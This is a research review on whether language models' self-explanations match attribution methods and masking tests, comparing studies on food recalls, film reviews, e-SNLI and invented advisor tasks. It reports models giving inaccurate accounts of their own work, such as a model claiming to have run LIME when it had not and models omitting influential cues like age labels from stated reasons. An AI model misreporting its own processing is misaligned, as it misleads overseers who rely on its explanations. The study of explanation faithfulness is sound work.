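In the preprint of the same study, Teofili and colleagues also asked each model how it had produced its scores. ChatGPT-5 most often claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formulas, but in several replies it said that the numbers were placeholders or came from simple rules. Claude described an informal comparison of the fields and said it had not run LIME in full. Llama named different methods for different records. Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of the models had run a formal attribution algorithm, so scores formatted as attributions may be no closer to real attributions than a plain list of words is.

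### Why food recalls gave more agreement

The other studies differ from the food-recall comparison in several ways at once. Three of these differences could plausibly explain the lower agreement.

The choice of attribution method clearly matters, because gradient × input and inverted gradient gave different results on the same food titles. But switching methods doesn't seem to improve agreement on film reviews. Self-explanations there showed no correlation with any of the three methods that Randl and colleagues tried, little or no agreement with LRP, and high disagreement with occlusion and LIME. These results come from different models and datasets, but it would be surprising if all six methods were the wrong choice for the same kind of text. Only LRP was tried on the news articles, so the method could still be responsible for the results there.

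Instruction tokens may have lowered the agreement with LRP, but they can't explain the result for ChatGPT, where occlusion and LIME deleted only words from the review. They probably don't explain the contrast between food recalls and film reviews found by Randl and colleagues either, who built their maps the same way for both tasks. Punctuation is a more likely explanation for that contrast, but it would have to matter much more in film reviews than in recall titles.

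Agreement may depend on how concentrated the evidence is, an explanation that fits the film reviews best. A food title often has a single decisive word, but annotators mark about five words in an 18-word review, and the model may need only some of them. Occlusion can then score several of the marked words at 0, and other methods may distribute importance differently. A reasonable self-explanation can therefore fail to match any of these methods closely.

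The news articles complicate this explanation. Annotators marked only 4% to 7% of the tokens, a much smaller share than in film reviews, but kappa with LRP was no higher. The marked passages were whole phrases in long articles, though, so the evidence still covered many more words than in a food title. Agreement may depend on how many words carry the evidence rather than their share of the text.

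The entity-resolution data would be a good test, because a single model number can decide whether two products match. Llama 3.1-8B has open weights, so researchers could compute gradient × input, LRP and LEMON for it and compare each with the model's own word scores. If concentration is the main cause, agreement should be higher for pairs that differ in one decisive word than for pairs that differ in many, with all three methods. If only gradient × input agreed with the self-explanations, the choice of method would be the better explanation.

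## Why the agreement may be indirect

On food recall titles, the words that three models named in their self-explanations correlated with their gradient × input scores. Randl and colleagues argue that this agreement is *indirect*, meaning that the two explanations correlate only because each correlates with the words that determine the correct label, not because the models can report, at least roughly, what their answers depended on.

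### The argument

The argument rests on three of their results:

1. Self-explanations correlate with human rationales, clearly on food recalls and to varying degrees on film reviews.
2. Attributions correlate with human rationales only on food recalls, where one or two words determine the label.
3. Self-explanations correlate with attributions in the same cases as human rationales do.

Randl and colleagues conclude that self-explanations and attributions each correlate directly with the ground truth "but not each other". Taken literally, this contradicts their finding of a positive correlation between the two on food recalls. They must mean that this correlation would disappear after controlling for the ground truth, which in practice is the set of words that annotators marked.

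They also write that such correlations appear when specific tokens clearly determine the "supervision signal". The term normally refers to the labels a model learns from, which would suggest that Gemma and Llama had trained on the recall labels. They had not, since the researchers prompted them zero-shot. The supervision signal is therefore best understood as the dependence of the correct label on particular words. "Salmonella" makes a recall biological whichever model reads the title, and a model can know this from general reading. (Fine-tuning on the labels might strengthen the link, but that is a separate question.)

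### Two causal pictures

Suppose a model reads the made-up title "Frozen chicken recalled due to salmonella" and answers "biological".

In the common-cause picture, "salmonella" affects the gradient × input score and the self-explanation separately. It raises the logit for "biological", and gradient × input detects this. When the researchers then ask for the most influential phrase, the model rereads the title along with the label and writes the phrase that people would usually give as the reason. It would write the same phrase if someone else had supplied the label.

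In the readout picture, the explanation also depends on how the model reached its answer. This is possible because attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones, including the position where it chose the label. It is not yet known whether models use this information when they explain themselves.

Both pictures predict that the model will name "salmonella" and that "salmonella" will have a high attribution score. Their predictions differ only when a less obvious word had the most influence on the answer. If the model had answered "biological" mainly because it associates chicken with bacteria, an accurate attribution method would give "chicken" a high score. The common-cause picture predicts that the model would still name "salmonella", while the readout picture predicts that it would name "chicken".

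Naming the right word therefore doesn't show that the model read its answer from its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a model's description of itself can be correct without introspection. For example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training, without inspecting its own architecture. To count as introspection, the description must causally depend on the internal state it describes.

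The two pictures can also both be partly true, since a model might combine general knowledge with some information about its own processing.

### What a partial correlation would show

A *partial correlation* measures how strongly two things correlate after removing what a third thing can explain. With $S$ for the self-explanation, $A$ for the attribution and $H$ for the human rationale,

$$r_{SA \cdot H} = \frac{r_{SA} - r_{SH}\, r_{AH}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SH}^2)(1 - r_{AH}^2)}}$$

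If $S$ and $A$ are related only through $H$, and both relations are linear, then $r_{SA} = r_{SH}\, r_{AH}$ and the partial correlation between $S$ and $A$ given $H$ is 0.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the self-explanation correlates with the human rationale at 0.7 and the attribution correlates with it at 0.4. A common cause alone then predicts a correlation of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 between the two explanations. If the observed correlation is 0.50, the partial correlation is

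$$\frac{0.50 - 0.28}{\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.84}} \approx 0.34$$

The rationale would then explain a little over half of the observed correlation, and something else would have to explain the rest.

Randl and colleagues report no partial correlations, although they had all three maps for every text. Without them, the third result supports their argument less than it seems to. When $r_{SH}$ is 0.7 and $r_{AH}$ is 0.4, $r_{SA}$ can be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.93, so finding it near their product, 0.28, would be informative. But if the model names almost the same words as the annotators, with $r_{SH}$ at 0.95, $r_{SA}$ must be between 0.09 and 0.67. A self-explanation that closely matches the human rationale will correlate with the attribution whenever the rationale does, regardless of how the model produced the explanation.

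The calculation would also fail on the simplest titles. If the model and the experts both mark only "salmonella", $r_{SH}$ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Texts with a single obvious word, where agreement is highest, therefore can't help distinguish direct from indirect agreement.

### Objections to the inference

Human rationales are a noisy measure of which words determine the label. Annotators miss words and mark too much or too little, so controlling for their choices removes only part of the common cause. Suppose the annotators' words correlate with the words that truly determine the label at $\rho$. A pure common cause then predicts

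$$r_{SA} = \frac{r_{SH}\, r_{AH}}{\rho^2}$$

With the invented correlations of 0.7 and 0.4, a $\rho$ of 0.75 raises the prediction from 0.28 to 0.50. The partial correlation of 0.34 would then come entirely from noise in the annotations, with no readout.

Researchers can estimate this noise by having two people annotate each text separately. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their annotations is $\rho^2$, so a correlation of about 0.56 would be enough to explain the example. This much noise is realistic, because the annotators Brandl and Eberle recruited agreed even less when annotating claims about climate change. Recall titles should be easier to annotate, but researchers would still need a second set of annotations for them.

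A partial correlation near 0 would not rule out a readout. A model that has learned from human writing may really rely on the words that people would mark. If it also reported them accurately, controlling for the human rationale would remove most of the evidence of the readout. A clearly positive value, corrected for noise, would still count against a pure common cause.

Another problem is that the researchers pooled correct and wrong answers. A model that labelled every biological and allergen title correctly, but always confused the other four hazards with one another, would have a macro-F1 of 0.33, about the same as theirs, and be wrong on 70 of the 200 titles. However, the experts' words explain the correct label, so mistakes should weaken the correlation between those words and the attributions, and gradient × input still correlated with the experts' words.

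The result on film reviews is harder to interpret. The argument depends on the contrast between the two tasks, but the lack of correlation on film reviews may partly reflect the spread of the scores and the comparison of phrases with graded scores, as Randl and colleagues acknowledge. The format may also help explain why self-explanations resemble human rationales more than attributions do, since self-explanations and human rationales are both lists of phrases and the prompt asked for equal numbers. However, the maps for food recalls had the same formats and still correlated, and a shared format can't make a model pick the same passages as a person. The contrast between the tasks is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

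### Three tests that could separate the pictures

| Test | Prediction of a common cause | Prediction of a readout |
|---|---|---|
| Use texts the model gets wrong | The named words are those a person would give for the label, even if the attribution marks others | The named words follow the attribution |
| Substitute another model's self-explanation | It matches the attribution as well as the model's own does | It matches the attribution less well |
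| Plant a cue that people would not name | The attribution marks the cue, but the model does not name it | Both pick out the cue |

All three assume that the attribution is faithful. If it isn't, a model's self-explanation could be correct and still disagree with the attribution, so a masking test or a controlled change to the text is a useful second check.

### Texts the model gets wrong

Some mistakes don't help us tell whether a model's self-explanation reports what drove its answer or only gives a plausible justification. Suppose a model labels "Peanut spread recalled due to salmonella" as an allergen recall. "Peanut" probably drove the answer, and a person asked to defend the answer would also pick "peanut", so we would expect the model to cite that word in either case.

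The useful mistakes are those where nothing in the title supports the label, such as "foreign bodies" for the frozen chicken title. Gemma-7B is a good candidate because "foreign bodies" was its default answer when the whole title was hidden. When it gives the same answer to a title about salmonella, the words of the title may have had little effect on its answer. If the agreement has a common cause, the model should still name a sensible phrase, perhaps "salmonella". An attribution might instead put most of its weight on the instructions.

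This test would require new human rationales, in which annotators mark the words that best support the label the model actually gave. The partial correlation could then control for these words instead.

Most existing comparisons include few explanations of wrong answers. Brandl and Eberle asked for explanations only after correct answers, and ChatGPT got at most 15 of its 100 film sentences wrong. The food recall data contain many more mistakes, and the researchers already have the explanations for them.

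### Another model's self-explanation

The substitution test follows the reasoning in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that a model with access to its own internal state should report on it better than another model that has seen the same text. For food recalls, one could show Gemma-7B a title and the label Llama 3-8B gave it, ask for the most influential phrase, and correlate that phrase with Llama's gradient × input scores. If Gemma's phrase correlated with the scores as strongly as Llama's own, there would be no reason to think Llama's phrase contained special information about Llama.

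The 2024 study includes a rough version of this test, with human experts in place of the second model. The experts' words correlated with the same attributions as the models' own words did, but without average correlations, it is unclear whether the models' words had a small advantage.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models recommend a financial advisor for each of 100 invented clients and name the three most influential of 18 client details. The lists from different models overlapped by 0.676 on average, whereas random lists would overlap by no more than about 0.17. This suggests that the models share ideas about what should matter in choosing an advisor. The average may be somewhat inflated, though, because four of the eight are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort.

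The models may also name the same details because the same details influence them. To check this, the researchers changed one detail at a time and measured how often the recommendation changed. Across the 18 details, the correlation between how often the models named a detail and its average influence was 0.903. Within a single reply, however, the correlation between the order of the three named details and their measured influence was only 0.349. In 57.6% of replies, an unnamed detail had more influence than the weakest of the three.

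A model could produce this pattern from general knowledge of finance, without insight into individual decisions. That knowledge would be enough to report that age and financial goals usually matter, but not to identify which one mattered for a particular client. But the second correlation is also much noisier, because it is based on rankings of only three details and each influence score comes from three queries.

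In another task, the models rated the risk of user prompts and cited risk categories as reasons for each rating. Among the categories present in a prompt, they were most likely to cite jailbreak attempts, which try to get around a model's safety rules. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the ratings. A human reviewer would readily point out a jailbreak attempt, which fits the common-cause explanation.

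Tests that directly substitute another model's explanations for a model's own give mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested free-text explanations by having other models predict how the explained model would answer related questions. Seeing the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. In all five model families, a model's own explanations helped more than another model's did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asked Llama to explain Qwen's behaviour and vice versa, and found no consistent advantage for a model explaining itself. The explainer's general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour.

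Studies that first train models to explain themselves also disagree about whether a model explains itself better than another model can. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a model was better than other models at predicting the effect of removing words from its own prompt. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also found that a model explained itself better than a second model could. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a second model trained on the same data about the first did just as well.

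Even a clear advantage for models explaining themselves would not prove that they read their explanations from their own internal states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the advantage could reflect differences in the models' training data. A model that learned to treat one consideration as important might both act on it and cite it, without checking what drove a particular answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds an architectural explanation, which is that a model handles its own activations more easily than another model's because they are already in its own format. The architectural explanation matters less for questions about removed words, because there the explaining model receives only text.

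An advantage would still rule out the simplest common-cause explanation, that every model draws on the same human ideas about what justifies a label. The results are mixed, so it is hard to say whether this explanation is wrong.

### A planted cue

The most direct test uses a planted cue, which researchers add to a text to sway the model's answer. This test is the most direct because the researchers know what changed the answer and can choose a cue that people would not think of naming.

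*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) tests attribution methods by planting actors' names in film reviews so that a name predicts the sentiment, although it is not evidence of the film's quality. Some attention heads responded to these names and changed the model's prediction. An attribution method built on those heads separated the planted names from other words better than the existing methods it was compared with. A planted cue can therefore also show which attribution map a self-explanation should be compared with. Asking the same model which words most influenced its prediction would complete the test.

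Most of the evidence on self-explanations comes from free-text explanations. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted single words into the input and checked whether the explanation mentioned a word that had changed the answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a text supports the statement that an older man is outdoors. Adding "greyish" before "building" raised the probability of "yes, it does" from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the explanation mentioned only that the man was sweeping the ground. In another example, the text described a teacher warning her students in a museum, and the statement was that she wants them to enjoy the trip. Adding "exultantly" to the statement changed the answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and the explanation mentioned the added word.

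The same cause explains both replies. A person would see why "exultantly" conflicts with a warning to be quiet, but would not expect the colour of a building to matter. The two examples were chosen to illustrate a method, so they can't show how often this happens.

Siegel and colleagues correlate whether an inserted word changed the answer with whether the explanation mentioned that word, across a dataset. Suppose, for example, that explanations mention 60% of the words that changed the answer and 20% of those that didn't. If half of all inserted words change the answer, the correlation is 0.41. If only 5% do, it falls to 0.21, even though the explanations are no worse. Explanations that repeat the whole text would mention every inserted word, so they would show no positive correlation.

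Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, balanced their data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. Before training, the correlation was near zero for Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. (Training the models to mention influential words raised it as high as 0.664.)

A correlation near zero is evidence against a readout, but a common cause doesn't quite predict it either. Some of the inserted words clearly affect the meaning. In one illustration, adding "secretly" to a sentence about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report makes a selfish motive more likely. A model that simply gave sensible reasons should mention such words more often than irrelevant ones. The test may have missed some mentions because it counted only forms of the inserted word, not synonyms.

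Siegel and colleagues also found that larger models were consistently more faithful, across 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models may have better access to their own processing, or they may be less easily swayed by words like "greyish", so that a sensible guess at the reason for their answer is right more often. Kalyvas and colleagues' study of edited texts fits the second explanation, since larger models' edits changed the label more often and also overlapped more with human rationales.

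The contrast is sharper for cues that people would consider improper. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added labels to material that language models judged, and checked whether the models' stated reasons mentioned them. A label indicating youth shifted verdicts strongly. On a dataset of factual answers, the reasons given by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned this label. The highest mention rates were 8% for Gemma 3-27B and 7.5% for Llama 3.3-70B.

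Models may also notice the influence of age but leave it out of their explanations, because they learn from people and from human feedback that age is a poor reason for a verdict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that a model could introspect without showing it in its responses. The ethnicity results are harder to explain as withholding, because a few judges often cited the ethnicity labels even though the labels had no consistent effect on verdicts.

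The best evidence against a pure common cause comes from models trained to have random preferences. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for the options' attributes. When asked how much weight they gave each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with their actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Without this fine-tuning, the same models' answers correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) explains that common sense can't produce accurate reports of random preferences.

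So models can sometimes report what drives their choices even when no person would guess it, but these reports describe lasting preferences that apply to many decisions. Fine-tuning may have stored these preferences in a form that both the choices and the reports draw on, which would also be a common cause, but one inside the model. A model could correctly report that price generally affects its choices without being able to identify which word in a review made it answer "negative".

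*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a test for single answers. A multiple-choice question contains a cue pointing to a wrong option, and the prompt presents that option as the model's answer and asks why the model chose it. In a second version, the cue points to a different wrong option but the answer in the prompt stays the same, so any change in the explanation must come from the cue. However, the cue now contradicts the answer, and a model with no access to its earlier computation could notice this just by reading the prompt. A changed explanation would therefore not by itself show that the model is reporting that computation.

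## Fine-tuning and masking tests of the two kinds of explanation

Researchers can also change the model, rather than plant a cue in the text, and check whether both kinds of explanation change with it. Fine-tuning a model on a task's labels alters how it gets from a text to an answer, and attributions computed from the fine-tuned model should reflect the difference. If the model's self-explanations draw on the same computation, they should change in the same direction.

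In 2024, Fayyaz and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this one. They compared extractive self-explanations with attention weights, gradient saliency and gradient × input, before and after fine-tuning. For each explanation, they measured its overlap with human rationales and how often hiding the chosen words changed the model's label.

### Training on the labels alone

The tests used three datasets in which annotators had marked the decisive words. In e-SNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it has to decide whether a passage of evidence supports or refutes a claim. MedicalBios has about 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians, and the model has to name each person's occupation.

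The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. The training data contained labels but no rationales. They could collect only self-explanations from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo because those models' weights are closed.

The researchers put a label into the prompt when they asked for an explanation, rather than having the model label the text and explain itself in the same chat. They used the correct label for the comparison with human rationales and the model's own earlier prediction for the masking test. For e-SNLI, they asked for the words "most relevant to understanding the relationship" between the two sentences, a request a model can answer without any information about how it reached a label.

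The first version of the study concluded that self-explanations matched human rationales better than attributions did. The second version, from October 2024, added FEVER, extended the fine-tuning from five epochs (passes through the training data) to ten, and largely reversed this conclusion. The table gives F1 scores against human rationales on e-SNLI, out of 100.

| Model and training | Explanation | Before | After |
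|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, five epochs (first version) | Self-explanation, long prompt | 50.93 | 50.58 |
| | Self-explanation, short prompt | 47.34 | 49.43 |
| | Gradient × input | 36.66 | 46.01 |
| Llama 3-8B, ten epochs (second version) | Self-explanation | 43.07 | 30.03 |
| | Gradient × input | 44.59 | 49.22 |

The two kinds of explanation did not change together in either model. Gradient × input's agreement with the human rationales rose by 9 points for Llama 2 and 5 points for Llama 3. The self-explanations' agreement with the rationales barely changed for Llama 2 and fell by 13 points for Llama 3.

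The gain for gradient × input makes sense because a model that learns to label sentence pairs correctly has to use the words that determine the label, and those words then get higher scores. In one pair, annotators had marked "dog" and "cat", and the same two words had the highest gradient × input scores after Llama 2 was fine-tuned, even though it was not trained on any rationales.

The Llama 2 result is roughly what one would expect if the two explanations agree only because both pick out the words that determine the label. A person would cite the same words for "contradiction" before and after the model is fine-tuned, so a self-explanation based on general knowledge should change little while the attribution improves. Fine-tuning could then even raise the agreement between them without any connection inside the model, because the attribution would have moved towards the words already in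 the self-explanation.

But that account doesn't predict the drop for Llama 3. The idea that models derive their explanations from their own computation doesn't predict it either, because Llama 3's computation moved towards the human rationales while its self-explanations moved away from them.

### Did fine-tuning damage the self-explanations?

A more mundane explanation is that ten epochs of training made Llama 3 worse at following instructions. The model learned to reply with only a label, so when asked for a list of words separated by vertical bars, it may return a label, too few words, or words that don't occur in the text. These errors would lower its score whether or not it had access to its own processing.

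Several details support this reading. Randomly chosen words scored about 27 on e-SNLI in the first version, so a score of 30.03 is close to what one would get by ignoring the text. The large drop also appears in the version with longer training. This comparison is loose because the two table entries are for different models, but the first version's masking results for Llama 3 (below) show the same contrast between five and ten epochs. Fayyaz and colleagues list instruction following as a limitation of prompting, and they had to adapt their parsing to each model's typical output.

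A simple check would be to give the fine-tuned model an unrelated listing task, such as naming the verbs in a sentence, and see whether it still complies. Another would be to have the original Llama 3 explain the fine-tuned model's labels. If the original model's lists still scored about 43, the damage would be to the fine-tuned model's ability to answer the request.

Until someone does this, I'd treat the fall from 43.07 to 30.03 as evidence about heavily fine-tuned classifiers, not about self-explanations in general. It still matters in practice, because a company that fine-tunes a model to sort documents and then asks it to justify its choices may get lists that are little better than random.

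The researchers also tracked the scores across epochs. In the first version, gradient × input and the short-prompt self-explanations both tended to move closer to human rationales during training, while accuracy on e-SNLI rose from near chance. A correlation with accuracy over so few epochs is weak evidence of a link, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

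More importantly for the question of agreement, the study never correlates the two explanations with each other. It compares each with the human rationales, and those scores put little limit on how much the two explanations could overlap. Suppose the human rationale, the model's self-explanation and the attribution each contain ten words from a text. With scores like Llama 3's after fine-tuning, the self-explanation would share three words with the rationale, and the attribution would share five. The self-explanation and the attribution could then have anywhere from zero to eight words in common.

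### When a model gives every text the same label

The masking test works only if the model's answer depends on the text. Before fine-tuning, the open models got only about a third of the e-SNLI pairs right, which is chance level for three labels, and they tended to give the same label regardless of the sentences. In the second version, hiding every word of both sentences changed none of Mistral's answers, while hiding the whole biography on MedicalBios changed all of them.

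When complete masking gives a flip rate of 0%, no explanation can do well on the test, and the human rationales, the gradient scores, the model's own list and a random selection all get about the same result. In the first version, the flip rates for Mistral and Llama 2 on e-SNLI were between 0.3% and 4%, whatever the researchers masked. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that this problem explains some earlier findings of unfaithful self-explanations. Randl and colleagues encountered a milder form of it in their masking curves, with Gemma's default answers.

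The attributions suggest where such a model's answers come from. In one example, Llama 2 wrongly answered "entailment", and gradient × input put most of the weight on the word "entailment" in the instructions. Across the dataset, gradient × input scores had a skewness of 3.37 before fine-tuning and 1.42 afterwards. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows when a few values are much larger than the rest. When the researchers hid the instructions as well as the sentences, the flip rate rose to as much as 100%.

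That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model that can't see the list of permitted labels is unlikely to repeat its answer. But if the answer did come from the instructions, a faithful explanation would have to name words in the instructions, and a model that must choose its words from the two sentences can't do this.

### Flip rates before and after fine-tuning

Llama 3-8B is the most informative case because, before fine-tuning, its answers did depend on the text. Hiding all of the text changed about 70% of its answers on both e-SNLI and MedicalBios. The table gives its flip rates.

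| Words hidden | e-SNLI, before (first version) | e-SNLI, after five epochs (first version) | e-SNLI, after ten epochs (second version) | MedicalBios, before (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 22.7–24.0% | 45.0–51.3% | 22.33% | 45.4–46.3% |
| Highest gradient × input | 26.7% | 58.0% | 46.00% | 40.7% |
| Marked by annotators | 31.7% | 62.0% | 51.00% | 43.1% |
| Chosen at random | 24.7% | 36.7% | 28.33% | 14.7% |

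The ranges cover the long and short prompts. In the first-version columns, the model's words and the highest-scoring words were limited to 20% of the text on e-SNLI and 13% on MedicalBios, while the other two rows used the same number of words as the annotators.

After ten epochs, the words the model named were no better than random ones. Masking them changed the label on 67 of 300 sentence pairs (22.33%), compared with 85 for random words, a gap small enough to be chance. Masking the words chosen by gradient × input changed 138 labels, so unlike the self-explanation, the attribution clearly identified words that the model needed.

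After five epochs, however, Llama 3's self-explanations beat random words by 8 to 15 points. Attributions still did moderately better. The drop to chance level after ten epochs fits the view that the longer training had damaged the replies. Such damage makes self-explanations do worse on this test because words that aren't in the text can't be hidden, and lists that are too short hide fewer words than the limit allows.

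The e-SNLI results from before fine-tuning are hardly informative about either method, because gradient × input scored 2 points above random words and the self-explanations scored slightly below them.

On MedicalBios, the self-explanations were about 5 points ahead of gradient × input before fine-tuning. That difference is only about five biographies, so it's safer to call the methods level, but both were far above random words. They were still level after five epochs, at 20.5% and 18.8%. The self-explanations had a clearer lead on this dataset in the first version's plausibility scores, where Llama 3's self-explanations had an F1 of 58 to 59 before fine-tuning, against 39 for gradient × input.

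The difference between the datasets seems to depend on whether the model could do the task. The open models handled the biographies reasonably well without fine-tuning, and hiding the words they named changed far more labels than hiding random words. For the two Llama models, these words were about as faithful as the attributions. For Mistral they were less faithful: hiding them changed 28% to 31% of the labels, compared with 44% to 50% for the two gradient methods. None of the three models could do e-SNLI before fine-tuning, and on that dataset the test reveals little about their explanations until the models are fine-tuned.

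Fayyaz and colleagues say attributions did better than self-explanations after fine-tuning because they have access to the model's internals. But hiding the words human annotators chose changed more labels than hiding the words from either method in every column except MedicalBios, where hiding the words from the self-explanations changed slightly more. This complicates the explanation, as the annotators' success did for Randl and colleagues, because people have no access to the model's internals.

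### Why agreement and faithfulness can come apart

The two explanations can agree without both being faithful. For example, suppose a model classifies the made-up review "A dull, tedious film" as "Negative" whenever at least one of the two adjectives is visible, and as "Positive" otherwise.

| What the model sees | Answer |
|---|---|
| Both adjectives | Negative |
| Only "dull" | Negative |
| Only "tedious" | Negative |
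| Neither | Positive |

Two explanations can be equally faithful without agreeing. For example, a model might name "dull" as the most influential word while the attribution gives its highest score to "tedious". If the two words play exactly the same part in the model's behaviour, and either one is enough to produce the label, then the explanations are equally faithful by any standard, even though they have no overlap.

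If both explanations pick "dull", they agree perfectly, but hiding "dull" leaves "tedious" in place and the answer stays "Negative", so both fail the masking test. "Dull" may still have contributed to the answer along with "tedious". That isn't possible in a collapsed model that answers "Negative" to every text, because neither adjective has any effect. The model may still name "dull" because people would, and an attribution map restricted to the review still has to rank some word first. If that word is "dull", the two explanations agree and are both wrong.

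Disagreement between two word lists is therefore informative only when exactly one set of words of the given length would pass the test, because then the lists can't both be faithful. Film reviews often don't meet this condition because they are full of redundant evidence. Asking for two words instead of one would fix the made-up example, since hiding both adjectives changes the label, but nobody knows in advance how many words a real text requires.

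The words an explanation cites can also be judged by more than one standard. A word is *necessary* if changing or removing it changes the answer, and *sufficient* if keeping it while removing the rest preserves the answer. "Dull" is sufficient but not necessary. A masking test checks necessity, so it counts redundant words like "dull" as failures.

Pawar and colleagues measured both properties for the client details and risk categories that eight recent models named as their reasons. The models chose these reasons from a fixed list of features, which makes their explanations more like extractive ones than free text. To test sufficiency, the researchers kept one detail about a client, replaced the other 17 with a marker for unknown values, and checked whether the model still recommended the same advisor.

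Necessity and sufficiency often ranked the named features differently. Their rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task, depending on the model, and at 0.38 to 0.87 in the risky-prompt rating task. An explanation that ranked a client's details perfectly by necessity could therefore score poorly on sufficiency. If an attribution captured one property and a self-explanation the other, they would disagree even if neither was wrong.

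Under both standards, models also left out features stronger than some they named. In 58.1% of advisor replies and 8.9% of risk ratings, an unnamed feature was more sufficient than the weakest named one. For GPT-5.4, the share of advisor replies with such an omission fell from 76% with reasoning off to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The model's ranking of its three reasons did not improve as steadily.

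### Unnatural text

Masking tests have another weakness. The gaps themselves may confuse a model that has rarely read text with missing words. The random baseline gives some idea of how much this matters. In the first version of Fayyaz and colleagues' paper, hiding random words changed 41.3% of GPT-3.5's answers on e-SNLI, the same rate as hiding the words it named under the long prompt that limited how many it could name. On the longer biographies, hiding random words changed only 5.5% of answers.

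Confusion accounts for only part of that 41.3%. In a short sentence pair, the relation between the sentences can depend on almost any content word, and hiding that word may make "neither" the correct answer. A flip rate can't separate these effects without a random baseline that hides the same number of words. When GPT-3.5 could name any number of words, its flip rate on e-SNLI was 74% to 77%, largely because more of the text was hidden.

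Masking more words can also change fewer answers. After five epochs of fine-tuning, masking the 20% of words with the most attention changed 69.7% of Llama 2's e-SNLI answers, while masking every word changed 63.0%. With no text left, the model gives a default label, which will often match its original answer.

Madsen and colleagues tried to address these problems in an earlier study of models from 2023. They told the model that the text might have gaps and let it answer "unknown", so it didn't have to guess when the evidence was masked. An explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text once the words it listed were masked. They tested word lists from five Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on film reviews, two sets of reading-comprehension questions, and pairs of texts where one may follow from the other.

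The results varied widely by model and task. Llama 2-70B named words that passed the test on the text pairs and on the bAbI-1 questions, but not on film reviews. Mistral-7B did far better than every other model on film reviews, despite its small size. To a human reader, bAbI-1 questions depend on two words, a person and a place, so Llama 2-70B's success there fits the idea that self-explanations do best when the evidence is concentrated. A film review usually has other clues left after the named words are masked, as in the Ned Kelly example.

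The tests included only texts that the model had classified correctly. This prevents some misleading results, but a model that always gives the same label is still right whenever that label happens to be correct, and those texts stay in the sample. The option to answer "unknown" is a better safeguard, if the model uses it.

They also argue that masking itself caused no problems. In a second condition, the model rewrote the text and redacted the important words itself. They reason that text the model had produced could not be unfamiliar to it, and the results were similar to those with automatic redaction. I find this only partly convincing. A model can write an odd text on request and still read it badly, and both conditions use the same kind of redaction marker. The results also weren't always similar, since Falcon-40B did much better with its own redactions on film reviews and one set of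 questions.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, questions whether tests of this kind suit self-explanations. Removing a comma can be enough to change a model's output, and the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. Faithfulness tests rarely measure this variation separately. Researchers could partly address this by reporting how often labels change when they alter nothing, or only something trivial, alongside the flip rate for the named words.

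### Tests that use whole texts

Three studies from 2026 give models complete inputs rather than text with gaps. All three examine free-text explanations, so they don't directly test the word lists that researchers compare with gradients and attention.

In February, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of related questions. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predict its answer, with and without seeing the explanation, for a second patient who differs in at most two respects. Most of the cases come from real datasets, which keeps the differences plausible.

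The measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%. No model can be expected to reach 100%, because answers vary from run to run. The ceiling estimated from repeated runs is about 78% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%.

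Some explanations misled the predictors. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the men and women were swapped.

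The explanations helped least on moral dilemmas (6.0%) and most on diabetes prediction (42.8%). Such a gain shows that an explanation contains information about the model's behaviour, but not which words of the input the model relied on.

*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, June 2026) uses a stricter test, which checks whether an explanation contains enough to account for the answer. The model answers and explains as usual, then writes alternative inputs that fit the explanation and answers those too. If the new answers follow the same distribution as the original one, the explanation is sufficient, judged by the model's own answers.

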